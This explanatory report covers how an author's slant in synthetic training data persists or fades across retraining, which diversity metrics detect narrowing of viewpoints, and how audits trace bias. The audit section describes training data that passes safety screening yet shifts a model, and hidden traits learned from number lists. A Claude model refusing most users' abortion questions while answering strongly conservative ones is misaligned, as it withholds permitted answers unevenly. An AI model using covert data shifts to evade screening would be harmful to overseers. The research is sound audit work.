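| 1 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 15.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 13.5 | – | – |

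The control is the best evidence that the model's own synthetic text caused the growth in bias. After four further rounds, the gap had grown by seven points with seeded synthetic text but had barely changed with human text. MMLU had fallen almost as far with human text as with synthetic text, so much of the lost ability came from training repeatedly on biographies.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Proskurina and colleagues stress that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run while the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. But they measured perplexity on the data from each training round, so it mostly reflects how predictable that data had become. Perplexity also fell in the control, from 16.07 to 12.01. MMLU is a better guide, and the model had already lost a fifth of its original MMLU score by the fourth round, when bias rose the most.

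Only the first seeded round clearly fits the claim, because the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU hardly moved. The gap in the control varied by almost two points without any trend, so a single 2.7-point increase isn't conclusive.

A less prominent set of runs supports the claim better. Every round in these runs restarted from the same earlier model, and only the data carried over. In the seeded version, the gap reached 17.5 after one round with no loss on MMLU. After five rounds it was 17.9, and the MMLU score had fallen by only three points. In the few-shot version, the gap rose to 19.7 by the fourth round, while the model became slightly better at identifying professions. Bias can evidently grow while a model remains useful, though nearly all of the growth in the seeded version came in the first round.

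The continuing few-shot run also shows that the gap can be an unreliable warning sign. The gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8 and then fell almost to where it started, but the model had not recovered. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent. The gap for attorneys, which had reached 44 points, disappeared, while a new gap of 25 points opened for teachers. Someone who tested only the first and last models would have concluded that the bias was stable.

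In the seeded run, the change in bias also varied by profession. The model started out 9 points worse at recognising male nurses than female ones and ended 43 points worse. For attorneys, the gap favouring men's biographies grew from 21 to 49 points. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen only from about 13.0 to 15.6. Some stereotypes weakened, including the one for interior designers. On CrowS-Pairs, a separate test that pairs stereotypical sentences with less stereotypical ones, the model preferred the stereotype slightly less often at the end than at the start.

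### The pull of the model's own tendencies

In both experiments, the slant that grew was mostly one the model already had. One possible explanation comes from research on *iterated learning*, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as learning from someone who learned in the same way, as happens with languages and social stereotypes. Over many generations, what learners pass on comes to reflect their own biases, because whatever is easy for them to learn spreads.

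Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They use the same updating rule as the earlier formula for author types. Each new model starts with the same prior weights on a set of hypotheses, such as different outlooks, and updates them on its predecessor's data. It then adopts the most probable hypothesis and generates data from it. The original data reaches later models only through their predecessors' output, while the prior acts again in every round. Ren and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the chain eventually settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours. A filter can prevent this by ruling out some hypotheses, and the chain then settles on a favoured one among the rest.

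In one test, a model invented acronyms after seeing 20 examples, and its answers became the examples for the next round. Models prefer common words, so the share of acronyms that were common words grew from four of the first 20 to about 94 per cent in the final round. Passing on only uncommon words kept that share to about 25 per cent on average, although the runs varied widely. In another test, a model learned from those of its own answers that a judge found most helpful, and its answers became steadily longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers made them lengthen more slowly. Both corrections required someone to know which bias to look for.

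Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested a similar theory by retraining models with 7 billion parameters for ten rounds. They started one chain from ordinary web text and another from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The chains began at 0.41 and 0.52 on a scale of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning, but ended at 0.31 and 0.33, so the starting data made almost no difference to the final scores.

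In both chains, the score rose for about three rounds before it fell. Guo and colleagues point out that the theory by Ren and colleagues doesn't predict this. Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests of comprehension and consistency held the score at 0.48, while keeping a random 70 per cent made no difference. These results concern grammar, and opinions might behave differently.

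The same pull can reduce a bias. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025), a small Google model rewrote and expanded its own instructions for three rounds without any retraining. Gender bias, measured from the meaning of the texts, rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the chain that started lowest, but fell from 0.180 to 0.134 and from 0.273 to 0.203 in the other two. The researchers conclude that the model has an equilibrium of about 0.11 to 0.13, though the highest chain was still well above it. A second measure, which counted stereotypical pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose in the chains that started at 0.080 and 0.180 and hardly changed in the third. This measure may have a different equilibrium, so whether a bias appears to grow can depend on how researchers measure it.

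### Properties of the starting data

The starting data still matters when some of it returns in later rounds. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) divided Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 groups of similar texts. They used small models to run two chains of 20 rounds on each group, adding new human text in every round. Generated text made up an eighth of the added text in one chain and a quarter in the other.

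Groups of texts with a more varied vocabulary generally lost more quality and variety, while groups with better writing lost less. Groups with more varied meaning also tended to keep more of their quality. These are correlations across existing groups, but they suggest that a prompt writer who rephrases the same few ideas in many ways does little to prevent these losses.

The effects mostly stayed within one kind of text. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on all three sources together, they found 21 significant links between a property of the human data and a later loss, and only three crossed from one source to another. This seems to conflict with the finding by Graham and colleagues that a slant in economics spreads to other subjects. However, Kovač and colleagues tracked quality and variety, not opinions, and told the model which kind of text to write.

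Their political test used tweets by US senators in five mixtures, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. Strong leans in either direction became weaker over the rounds. A moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. The leftward shift in these moderate cases is the opposite of GPT-2's drift to the right, which suggests that the direction depends on the models and the data, not on retraining itself.

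The range of positions also narrowed, which the average did not show. Neutral tweets gradually replaced those at both extremes, while the share of moderately partisan ones stayed about the same. A developer who tracked only the average lean of the strongly partisan mixtures would have seen bias decline, even though the models were losing the most distinctive views.

### Implications for one author's slant

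None of these studies used data from a single prompt writer, and most of the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Larger models may reproduce their data more accurately, which would reduce δ, but they may also have stronger tendencies of their own. The biases came from pretraining or from large collections of human text. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how retraining affects a slant in general than of how it affects one person's opinions.

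They do suggest that an author's slant should last longest when it agrees with the model's own. If it doesn't, and the author is no longer involved, retraining may gradually remove it. Suppose a dataset has the 87 per cent share of job-loss answers from the earlier example, and the model's own tendency is an even split. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the share falls to 80 per cent after one round, 62 per cent after five and 54 per cent after ten.

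Continued selection changes the outcome. If the same author also favours job-loss answers by 1.5 to 1 in every round, the share x stops changing when

x = 0.8 · 1.5x / (1 + 0.5x) + 0.2 · 0.5

The solution is about 76 per cent, so the author's preference and the model's tendency balance, and neither completely overrides the other. If the model's own tendency were 70 per cent instead of 50, the solution would be about 86 per cent.

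The one-fifth rate is invented, and no study has measured the actual rate for opinions. A developer could estimate it by retraining a model once on an unfiltered sample of its own answers and comparing its positions before and after. Any consistent movement would come from the model and the sampling method, because the author would not have selected any of the answers.

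## What diversity metrics detect

Developers measure a model's positions before and after retraining less often than they report a *diversity metric*, a number that summarises how much the texts in a set differ from one another. Most of these metrics compare words or general subject matter, so a dataset can score well even if every text in it takes the same side.

### Repeated words and phrases

*Distinct-n* measures how rarely a dataset repeats itself. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and

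distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A score of 1 means no sequence occurs twice. Suppose a dataset consists of the sentences "Most studies find that raising the minimum wage lowers employment" and "Most studies find that raising the minimum wage raises employment". They have 18 two-word sequences, of which 11 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.61. If the second sentence becomes "A higher wage floor costs jobs, according to the bulk of research", nothing repeats and the score rises to 1, although the two sentences now agree. The score also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so only datasets of similar length can be compared fairly.

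*Self-BLEU* builds on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a dataset against all the others and averages the results. A high score means a lot of repetition, so *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* subtracts it from 1 to measure variety.

A dataset's *compression ratio* is its size as plain text divided by its compressed size. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. But gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, so it misses phrases that recur further apart. Tripto and colleagues apply the ratio to parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, to find repeated sentence structures even where the words differ.

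A prompt writer could improve all of these scores just by asking for paraphrases.

### Distances in meaning

Other metrics start from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The most common one is the mean embedding distance:

mean distance = average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of texts

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of two texts, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated.

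This average hardly changes once a dataset is fairly varied. If a large dataset covers k unrelated subjects equally often, and texts on the same subject are identical, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from two subjects to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a metric without this weakness:

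Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

- K is the similarity matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of texts, with 1 for each text compared with itself.
- n is the number of texts.
- λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1. If the texts fall into unrelated groups of identical texts, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the dataset.

The negated sum is the entropy of the eigenvalues. The exponential of this entropy is an effective number of different texts, which ranges from 1 if all the texts are identical to n if no two have anything in common. If the texts cover k equally common subjects, the score is k, so texts on 100 subjects score twice as high as texts on 50.

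### An example with four texts

Suppose four texts argue for free markets. One opposes rent control, another farm subsidies, another a state-run railway and another licences for hairdressers. If the subjects are so different that every pair of texts has a similarity of 0, K/4 has four eigenvalues of 1/4. The entropy is log 4, so the Vendi score is 4, the highest possible for four texts.

Another set contains four nearly identical texts about the minimum wage, but two conclude that it reduces employment and two that it does not. If every pair has a similarity of 0.95, K has one eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85 and three of 0.05. Dividing the eigenvalues by 4 gives one of 0.9625 and three of 0.0125. Their entropy is about 0.201, so the Vendi score is e^0.201, or about 1.2.

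| Set of texts | Mean distance | Vendi score | Number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free markets | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Minimum wage | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2 |

Both metrics rank the free-market set as far more diverse, but counting positions reverses the order. The similarity values in this example are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) first tried comparing opinions by their average embedding similarity, but abandoned this because the embeddings were too sensitive to wording. Its replacement score combines features such as vocabulary, sentence length and word pairs, which are even less informative about opinions.

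The Vendi formula itself can count positions, because Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function. If similarity is 1 for two texts that take the same position and 0 otherwise, the scores become 1 and 2, but someone first has to determine which position each text takes.

Karouzos and colleagues included a metric based on a classifier that checks whether one output contradicts another. An accurate classifier would find contradictions in four of the six pairs in the minimum-wage set. It would find none in the free-market set, but because those four texts answer different questions, it would also find none if people with opposing ideologies had written them.

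### Tests with known topics

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based metrics on data with controlled diversity. It distinguished variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly the texts are spread across them) and disparity (how different the topics are). For each property, the study used series of five datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, in which only that property changed. In the variety test, for example, the number of topics rose from 10 to 50. A metric scored 1 if it put all the datasets in the right order.

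Graph entropy, a metric that links the texts into a network by their embeddings, had the best average, 0.88. The Vendi score averaged 0.77. Mean embedding distance did much worse, averaging about half what it had on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its results also depended on the embedding model. With one model it was weak on both variety and balance, and with another it was weak on variety but strong on balance.

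No metric responded to only one of the three properties. A fall in the Vendi score could therefore mean that a dataset has lost topics or that one topic has become dominant. Su and colleagues also used Wikipedia topics as their labels, so a metric could score perfectly on their test and still fail to detect a complete loss of disagreement about the minimum wage.

### Comparisons with human judgement

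Tevet and Berant created an influential test of diversity metrics in 2021. Crowdworkers wrote sets of texts with high or low diversity, and a good metric should separate the two kinds of set. The main scores are a rank correlation and the best accuracy achievable with a single cut-off. Another part of the test used the temperature setting as the label instead of human judgement. According to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), Tevet and Berant also found that people often confuse the variety of texts with their quality.

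The test is still in use. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) ran a newer metric on it and found that its accuracy was 3.7 to 21 per cent lower than that of an embedding-based metric. The paper also reports that one of the datasets is flawed because its low-diversity sets paraphrase unusually dramatic story endings, to which a language model assigns low probability for reasons unrelated to diversity. These tests cover general differences in content, not viewpoints.

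*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared an embedding metric with human judgements of viewpoints. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, either with no persona or with a persona at one of four levels of detail. Another model split the answers into individual opinions and dropped small talk and factual statements. Yao then measured the opinions' mean embedding distance, number of clusters and Vendi score. A one-sentence persona giving an occupation increased the distance for every model, but adding details such as age, race and location did not consistently increase it further.

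In the human test, 27 people compared pairs of answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They chose the answer with "a broader range of substantively different viewpoints". In 42 pairs, one prompt gave only an occupation and the other added demographic details. Two people judged each of these pairs. They found the occupation-only answer broader in 38.1 per cent of the 84 judgements, the more detailed one broader in 28.6 per cent, and the two about the same in 32.1 per cent. This is consistent with the metric, but the difference was not statistically significant.

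When Yao compared occupations with full biographies, the biographies slightly increased the mean distance on most models, but participants judged the occupation-only answers broader 44 per cent of the time and the biography answers broader 27.4 per cent of the time. This difference was not significant either. Yao had told participants not to count biographical details as viewpoints, which may explain why their judgments differed from the metric, since embeddings also reflect such details.

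The judgements were not very reliable. In the demographic comparison, the two people who judged a pair agreed 52.4 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.298, where 1 is perfect. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators judged whether two correct maths solutions used the same approach and agreed on 80 per cent of 80 pairs, though they had fewer options to choose from. Yao's participants also read single answers, whereas the metrics describe whole sets. Yao does not treat the study as a validation of mean distance.

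### Labelling the stance of each text

A more direct method is to label each text's position and calculate the entropy for each question:

H(q) = −Σ_s p(s | q) · log p(s | q)

where p(s | q) is the share of answers to question q that take position s. The exponential of H(q) is the effective number of positions. For the earlier dataset in which 87 per cent of the answers about the minimum wage predict job losses, it is about 1.5, compared with 2 for an even split. It would also be 1.5 if 87 per cent of the answers predicted no job losses, so a developer needs to report the direction of the slant separately.

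Combining questions before calculating the entropy can hide narrowing. If every answer supports a higher minimum wage and every answer opposes rent control, "support" and "oppose" might be equally common overall, even though all the answers to each question take the same position. Finding a shared ideology across unrelated questions, as in the free-market set, requires a common scale, such as the left–right scores that Graham and colleagues used.

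If "balanced" is labeled as a single position, a model that always presents both sides has an entropy of zero. A model that argues for a random side each time has high entropy but shows each user only one view. A developer should therefore measure the range of views within each answer as well as across answers.

Classifier errors can also create the appearance of disagreement. If a classifier mislabels a fraction e of the answers on each side, and p is the true share of one position, the measured share is

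p_measured = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a completely one-sided dataset appears to have a 90 to 10 split, or 1.4 effective positions. Checking a sample by hand gives an estimate of the error rate, e. If p_measured is the measured share of one side, its corrected share is (p_measured − e)/(1 − 2e). This correction only works if both sides are mislabelled at the same rate.

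In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how common such errors are. They took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from the debating site Kialo and had GPT-4o expand each one into five differently worded arguments. They then asked 12 models and some people to count the distinct opinions in passages that combined several arguments. The best model was right 36.2 per cent of the time, and people were right 44 per cent of the time. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5 per cent of the models' counts were too high, apparently because the models mistook new wording for new opinions. An automatic count of opinions could therefore rise when only the wording has become more varied.

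Identifying a side was easier. When models had to match a single argument to its original opinion, the best one chose an opinion on the correct side 95 per cent of the time. But on passages that mixed arguments from both sides, GPT-4o, the most accurate model, identified the majority side 76.4 per cent of the time, against 85.6 per cent for people. Of the 34 passages that all the models got wrong, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Careful one-sided answers often make similar concessions, so a classifier might mistake them for answers from the opposing side.

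### Choosing a reference population

An even split is not always the right target. On whether human activity is warming the planet, the dataset with the highest entropy would give half its answers to a claim that the evidence contradicts. An alternative is to compare the dataset with the views of a chosen population. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

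JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(s) log₂(P(s)/M(s)) + ½ Σ Q(s) log₂(Q(s)/M(s))

- P(s) is the share of position s in the dataset, and Q(s) is its share in the reference population.
- M(s) is the average of P(s) and Q(s).

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no positions in common. For the dataset in which 87 per cent of answers predict job losses, the result is 0.12 if the reference population is evenly split and less than 0.001 if 85 per cent of that population expects job losses. A prompt writer could make the same dataset look slanted or representative by choosing a different reference population, so the choice needs a published justification.

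### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many viewpoints a single answer covers. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant gave an opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. They then grouped people who had voted alike and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

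On average, a model's answer covered 39 per cent of the viewpoints on a question. Combining all eight models' answers raised coverage to 69 per cent, so about three in ten viewpoints were missing from every model's answer. Because the groups came from people's votes, the researchers did not have to list the positions themselves.

A coverage score depends on how much weight rare views receive. In an example about gun control, an answer covers two of six viewpoints, one held by about 61 per cent of participants and the other by about 5 per cent. Its score is 0.33 if all viewpoints count equally and 0.66 if they count in proportion to their support. Equal weights are better for detecting the loss of a minority view, but they give fringe positions as much influence on the score as common ones.

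A bland centrist answer can also seem neutral while leaving out most people's views. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with an earlier study's ratings of political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

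The researchers also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the human ratings on 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and automated scores, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time. Ranking the eight models by predicted scores alone lowers the correlation with the human ranking to about 0.26 and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. The models' scores were close together, which makes any ranking unstable, but the automated judge still seems better suited to rough screening than to replacing human raters.

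*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's comments into separate claims and measures coverage by how many of them a model's answer includes. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. *POW* (2025) maps which political positions a model will argue for. One model covered 53 per cent of the map but mostly favoured authoritarian views, so a model can cover a wide range of positions without being evenly spread across them.

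### Finding questions that nobody asked

No metric calculated from a dataset alone can show that it lacks questions about unpaid care work. That requires an outside list of questions, preferably from people with no part in writing the prompts. Tripto and colleagues use a formula for the themes in human comments that also works for questions:

coverage = Σ w_k · c_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the importance of question k, and c_k is 1 if the dataset contains a matching example and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer samples 300 economics questions from real users and finds no match for 60 of them. The dataset then misses about 20 per cent of what these users ask, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Questions that users rarely ask could still be missing from both the sample and the dataset.

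Developers can also compare two datasets directly. Yao calculated the share of opinion clusters in one dataset that had no close match in another. This measure would suit comparing data from one prompt writer with data from fifty. Two random halves of the same model's output differed by about 30 per cent, so only a larger difference would be meaningful.

The table lists the kinds of narrowing that each measure can establish.

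| Measure | Coverage | Position | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, Self-BLEU, compression ratio | No | No | Yes |
| Mean embedding distance | Weakly | No | Partly |
| Vendi score with ordinary embeddings | Among subjects in the data | No | Partly |
| Contradictions between answers | No | Partly | No |
| Stance entropy for each question | No | Yes | No |
| Distance from a reference population | No | Relative to that population | No |
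| Share of known viewpoints covered | No | Yes, for missing views | No |
| Share of an outside list of questions covered | Yes | No | No |

Perplexity cannot replace any of these, because it can improve while bias grows, as it did in the biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues.

### When a metric becomes a target

A metric becomes less informative once a developer uses it to select or improve data. In the earlier dataset with 435 answers that predict job losses and 65 that don't, the developer could reach maximum entropy by discarding 370 of the job-loss answers, even if the 65 opposing answers were all caricatures.

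Scrambled sentences and nonsense words can also raise a diversity score based on repetition. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* therefore requires that a reliable metric not reward them. Less obvious changes that raise a score can also make the text worse. When Zhu and colleagues raised the distinct-5 score of generated stories, the stories became less like real ones.

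Metrics based on meaning have a similar problem. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares its own method for training models to write more varied stories with DDPO. The new method's advantage in diversity was 10.5 per cent according to an automated metric but 31.25 per cent according to human raters. The researchers suggest that raters gave DDPO less credit for variety because its stories were worse. This tendency to confuse quality with variety may be useful, since a set of incoherent stories offers readers little real choice.

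A model can also inflate its viewpoint coverage score by listing more views, including ones that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that the views are valid as well as counting them, which requires a definition of validity. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. The second criterion could let in a popular falsehood.

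The scoring rule can change along with the model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to include several perspectives in one answer. It also rewrites the instructions for an existing benchmark's automated judge. The judge originally assessed whether a whole answer represented a particular user's view, but now gives credit if that view appears anywhere in a broader answer. This suits models trained to give several perspectives, but the new scores can't be compared with scores from the original instructions.

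Developers can also choose a favourable metric after seeing the results. *Exploring the Influence of Synthetic Training Data Diversity* (Schaffelder, 2025) found that different metrics led to different conclusions about model collapse. A prompt writer who wants credible evidence of a wide range of views should choose the measures before generating the data, and have someone else label the positions in a sample not used in selection.

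## What audits detect

An audit systematically examines a dataset or model for a slant or another property that its makers may not have reported. Auditors can study the training data, the model's answers or its internal activity. Showing where a slant came from is usually the hardest part, because a prompt writer, a generating model and a system prompt can each lead to the same answers.

### Records of who wrote what

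A provenance record shows how each training example was produced. For synthetic data, it would list the prompt's writer, the seed examples, the generating model and its settings, and the rule used to accept the answer. An auditor could then calculate each writer's share of the dataset. The auditor could also calculate the effective sample size, given an estimate of how similar one writer's examples are to each other.

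The record is more useful if it includes rejected answers. An auditor who has only the finished dataset can't tell how much of the dataset's lean came from the prompts and how much from the filter. In the earlier minimum-wage example, an auditor with the rejected answers would see that the filter kept job-loss answers twice as often as the others.

No published audit of synthetic data appears to have used records this detailed. The nearest precedent is the crowdworker data that Geva and colleagues studied. Names alone can also be misleading, because if ten people fill in one colleague's template, the record lists ten authors even though one person made most of the choices.

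### Labelling and screening the data

An auditor without such records can still label the positions in the text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for six datasets behind three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, and two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. The net stance on a policy is

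stance = (S − O)/(S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support it and O the number that oppose it.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the data used before fine-tuning, but 6.3 in the fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3. Only about 2.6 per cent of the fine-tuning documents leaned either way, so a developer who read 200 at random would expect to find about five that did. Spot-checking could easily miss the imbalance.

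The stances in the data also correlated with those of the models, at 0.88 on average. Ceron and colleagues note that this doesn't establish a cause. Each correlation compares only eight policies, and the stances in the four datasets used before fine-tuning correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own.

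The labels contain errors too. The classifier found 59 per cent of left-leaning news articles but 75 per cent of right-leaning ones. On web documents, the figures were 81 and 89 per cent. Correcting for these misses, but not for false positives, would multiply the measured ratio of left to right by about 1.1 to 1.3. Two human annotators agreed closely on environmental policy (a chance-corrected score of 0.89 out of 1) but much less on financial policy (0.48).

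Developers more often screen data for harmful content, such as abuse or instructions for violence. Such a screen is not designed to reject a polite argument against minimum wages. The economics and music datasets that Graham and colleagues used all passed OpenAI's check but still shifted the model's politics. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still change a model for the worse. In subliminal learning, the data can consist entirely of numbers, so even a careful reader may find nothing to object to.

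### Questioning the model

An opinion survey asks the model to agree or disagree with a list of statements. Answers can depend heavily on phrasing, so Ceron and colleagues tested six versions of each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning. They combined every version with 12 different instructions and asked for 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 per statement. This gives a fairly stable measure of what a model says when asked for its opinion, but few users talk to a chatbot this way.

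Open-ended prompts are closer to ordinary use. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about one of five topics and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. Two language models from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

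Timoneda counted refusals as results instead of discarding them. On abortion, GPT answered every user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. An audit that averaged only the answers would have missed these differences in refusal.

Averages can also hide changes between versions of a chatbot. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only the conservatives. Timoneda reports that the average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would not have revealed the change. The audit can't identify the cause, because developers disclose only part of how they build a system. The cause might be the training data, human feedback, a system prompt or a filter on the output.

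To find the cause, an auditor needs to compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues had that version, so they could attribute the changes they found to fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison with a commercial product, because the company may never release the earlier version. The comparison also covers only the subjects the auditor thinks to ask about.

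### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A *persona vector* is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. Researchers typically find it by averaging the activations when the model is prompted to show the trait, then subtracting the average when it is prompted to avoid the trait. An auditor can then measure how far fine-tuning has shifted the model's activations in that direction.

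Persona vectors can give a detailed picture of a model's habits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), whether a trait came naturally to a model matched whether experts considered it desirable for 16 of 17 clinical traits. The standard procedure could not extract some traits, but the researchers could recover a missing direction from a related fine-tuned model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that the method can detect a trait only if the model expresses it strongly in coherent text, and that the language model used to judge this text may be biased toward a particular way of expressing the trait.

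If the auditor also has the training data, persona vectors can help find the examples responsible for a trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with an estimate of how much each training example changed the model. But the auditor has to name the trait first, so someone looking for flattery will not find a preference for free markets.

A second method doesn't require the auditor to name a trait. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations across the texts and translated the average into words. They also added an enlarged version of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, and the model then wrote text like its fine-tuning data.

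The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases after asking five further questions. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions. One model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, and the first agent identified this without asking the model anything. The method can therefore reveal at least some traits that can't be seen in the data.

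The 91 per cent figure is based on a fairly lenient standard. For models trained on false facts, the agent needed only to name the topic, such as cake baking. An agent that examined Econ-Right might report that the model was trained on economics and miss its slant.

The traces also became much weaker when the training data was more varied. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning data, no agent averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, however, half of the left-leaning shift remained when the training data was mixed equally with generic questions. The two studies used different models and data, but a slant might well remain after its traces become too weak to detect.

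Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies. They trained a tool to describe the activations of two models with one list of features, some of which only one model could use. Without being directed toward political topics, the tool found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the latter feature made Llama generate claims of American superiority.

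In a simulation, reserving features for each model made the tool better at finding real differences but raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the false alarms because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. Someone still has to interpret the features. All these methods also require access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

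### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

Grok is a useful public case because Musk has openly tried to change its political answers. However, there is no public evidence that he wrote the prompts for its training set, so it is not a confirmed case of single-author data.

In June 2025, Musk announced that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he also asked users of X to submit "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. The plan amounted to a self-consuming loop in which one company, and perhaps one person, would decide what counted as an error in every subject.

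Musk was still describing this approach in September, when he said Grok would examine a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and then rewrite the page (Fortune, 2025). TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a way to clean up Grok's training data with synthetic corrections.

The visible result was Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia's articles were often almost entirely copied from Wikipedia. There appears to be no public confirmation that xAI trained a released Grok model on a rewritten corpus. *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (Free Press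 Journal, 2026) reports that Musk told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that Grok would learn from their internal work. That work would be a different source of data, with many more contributors.

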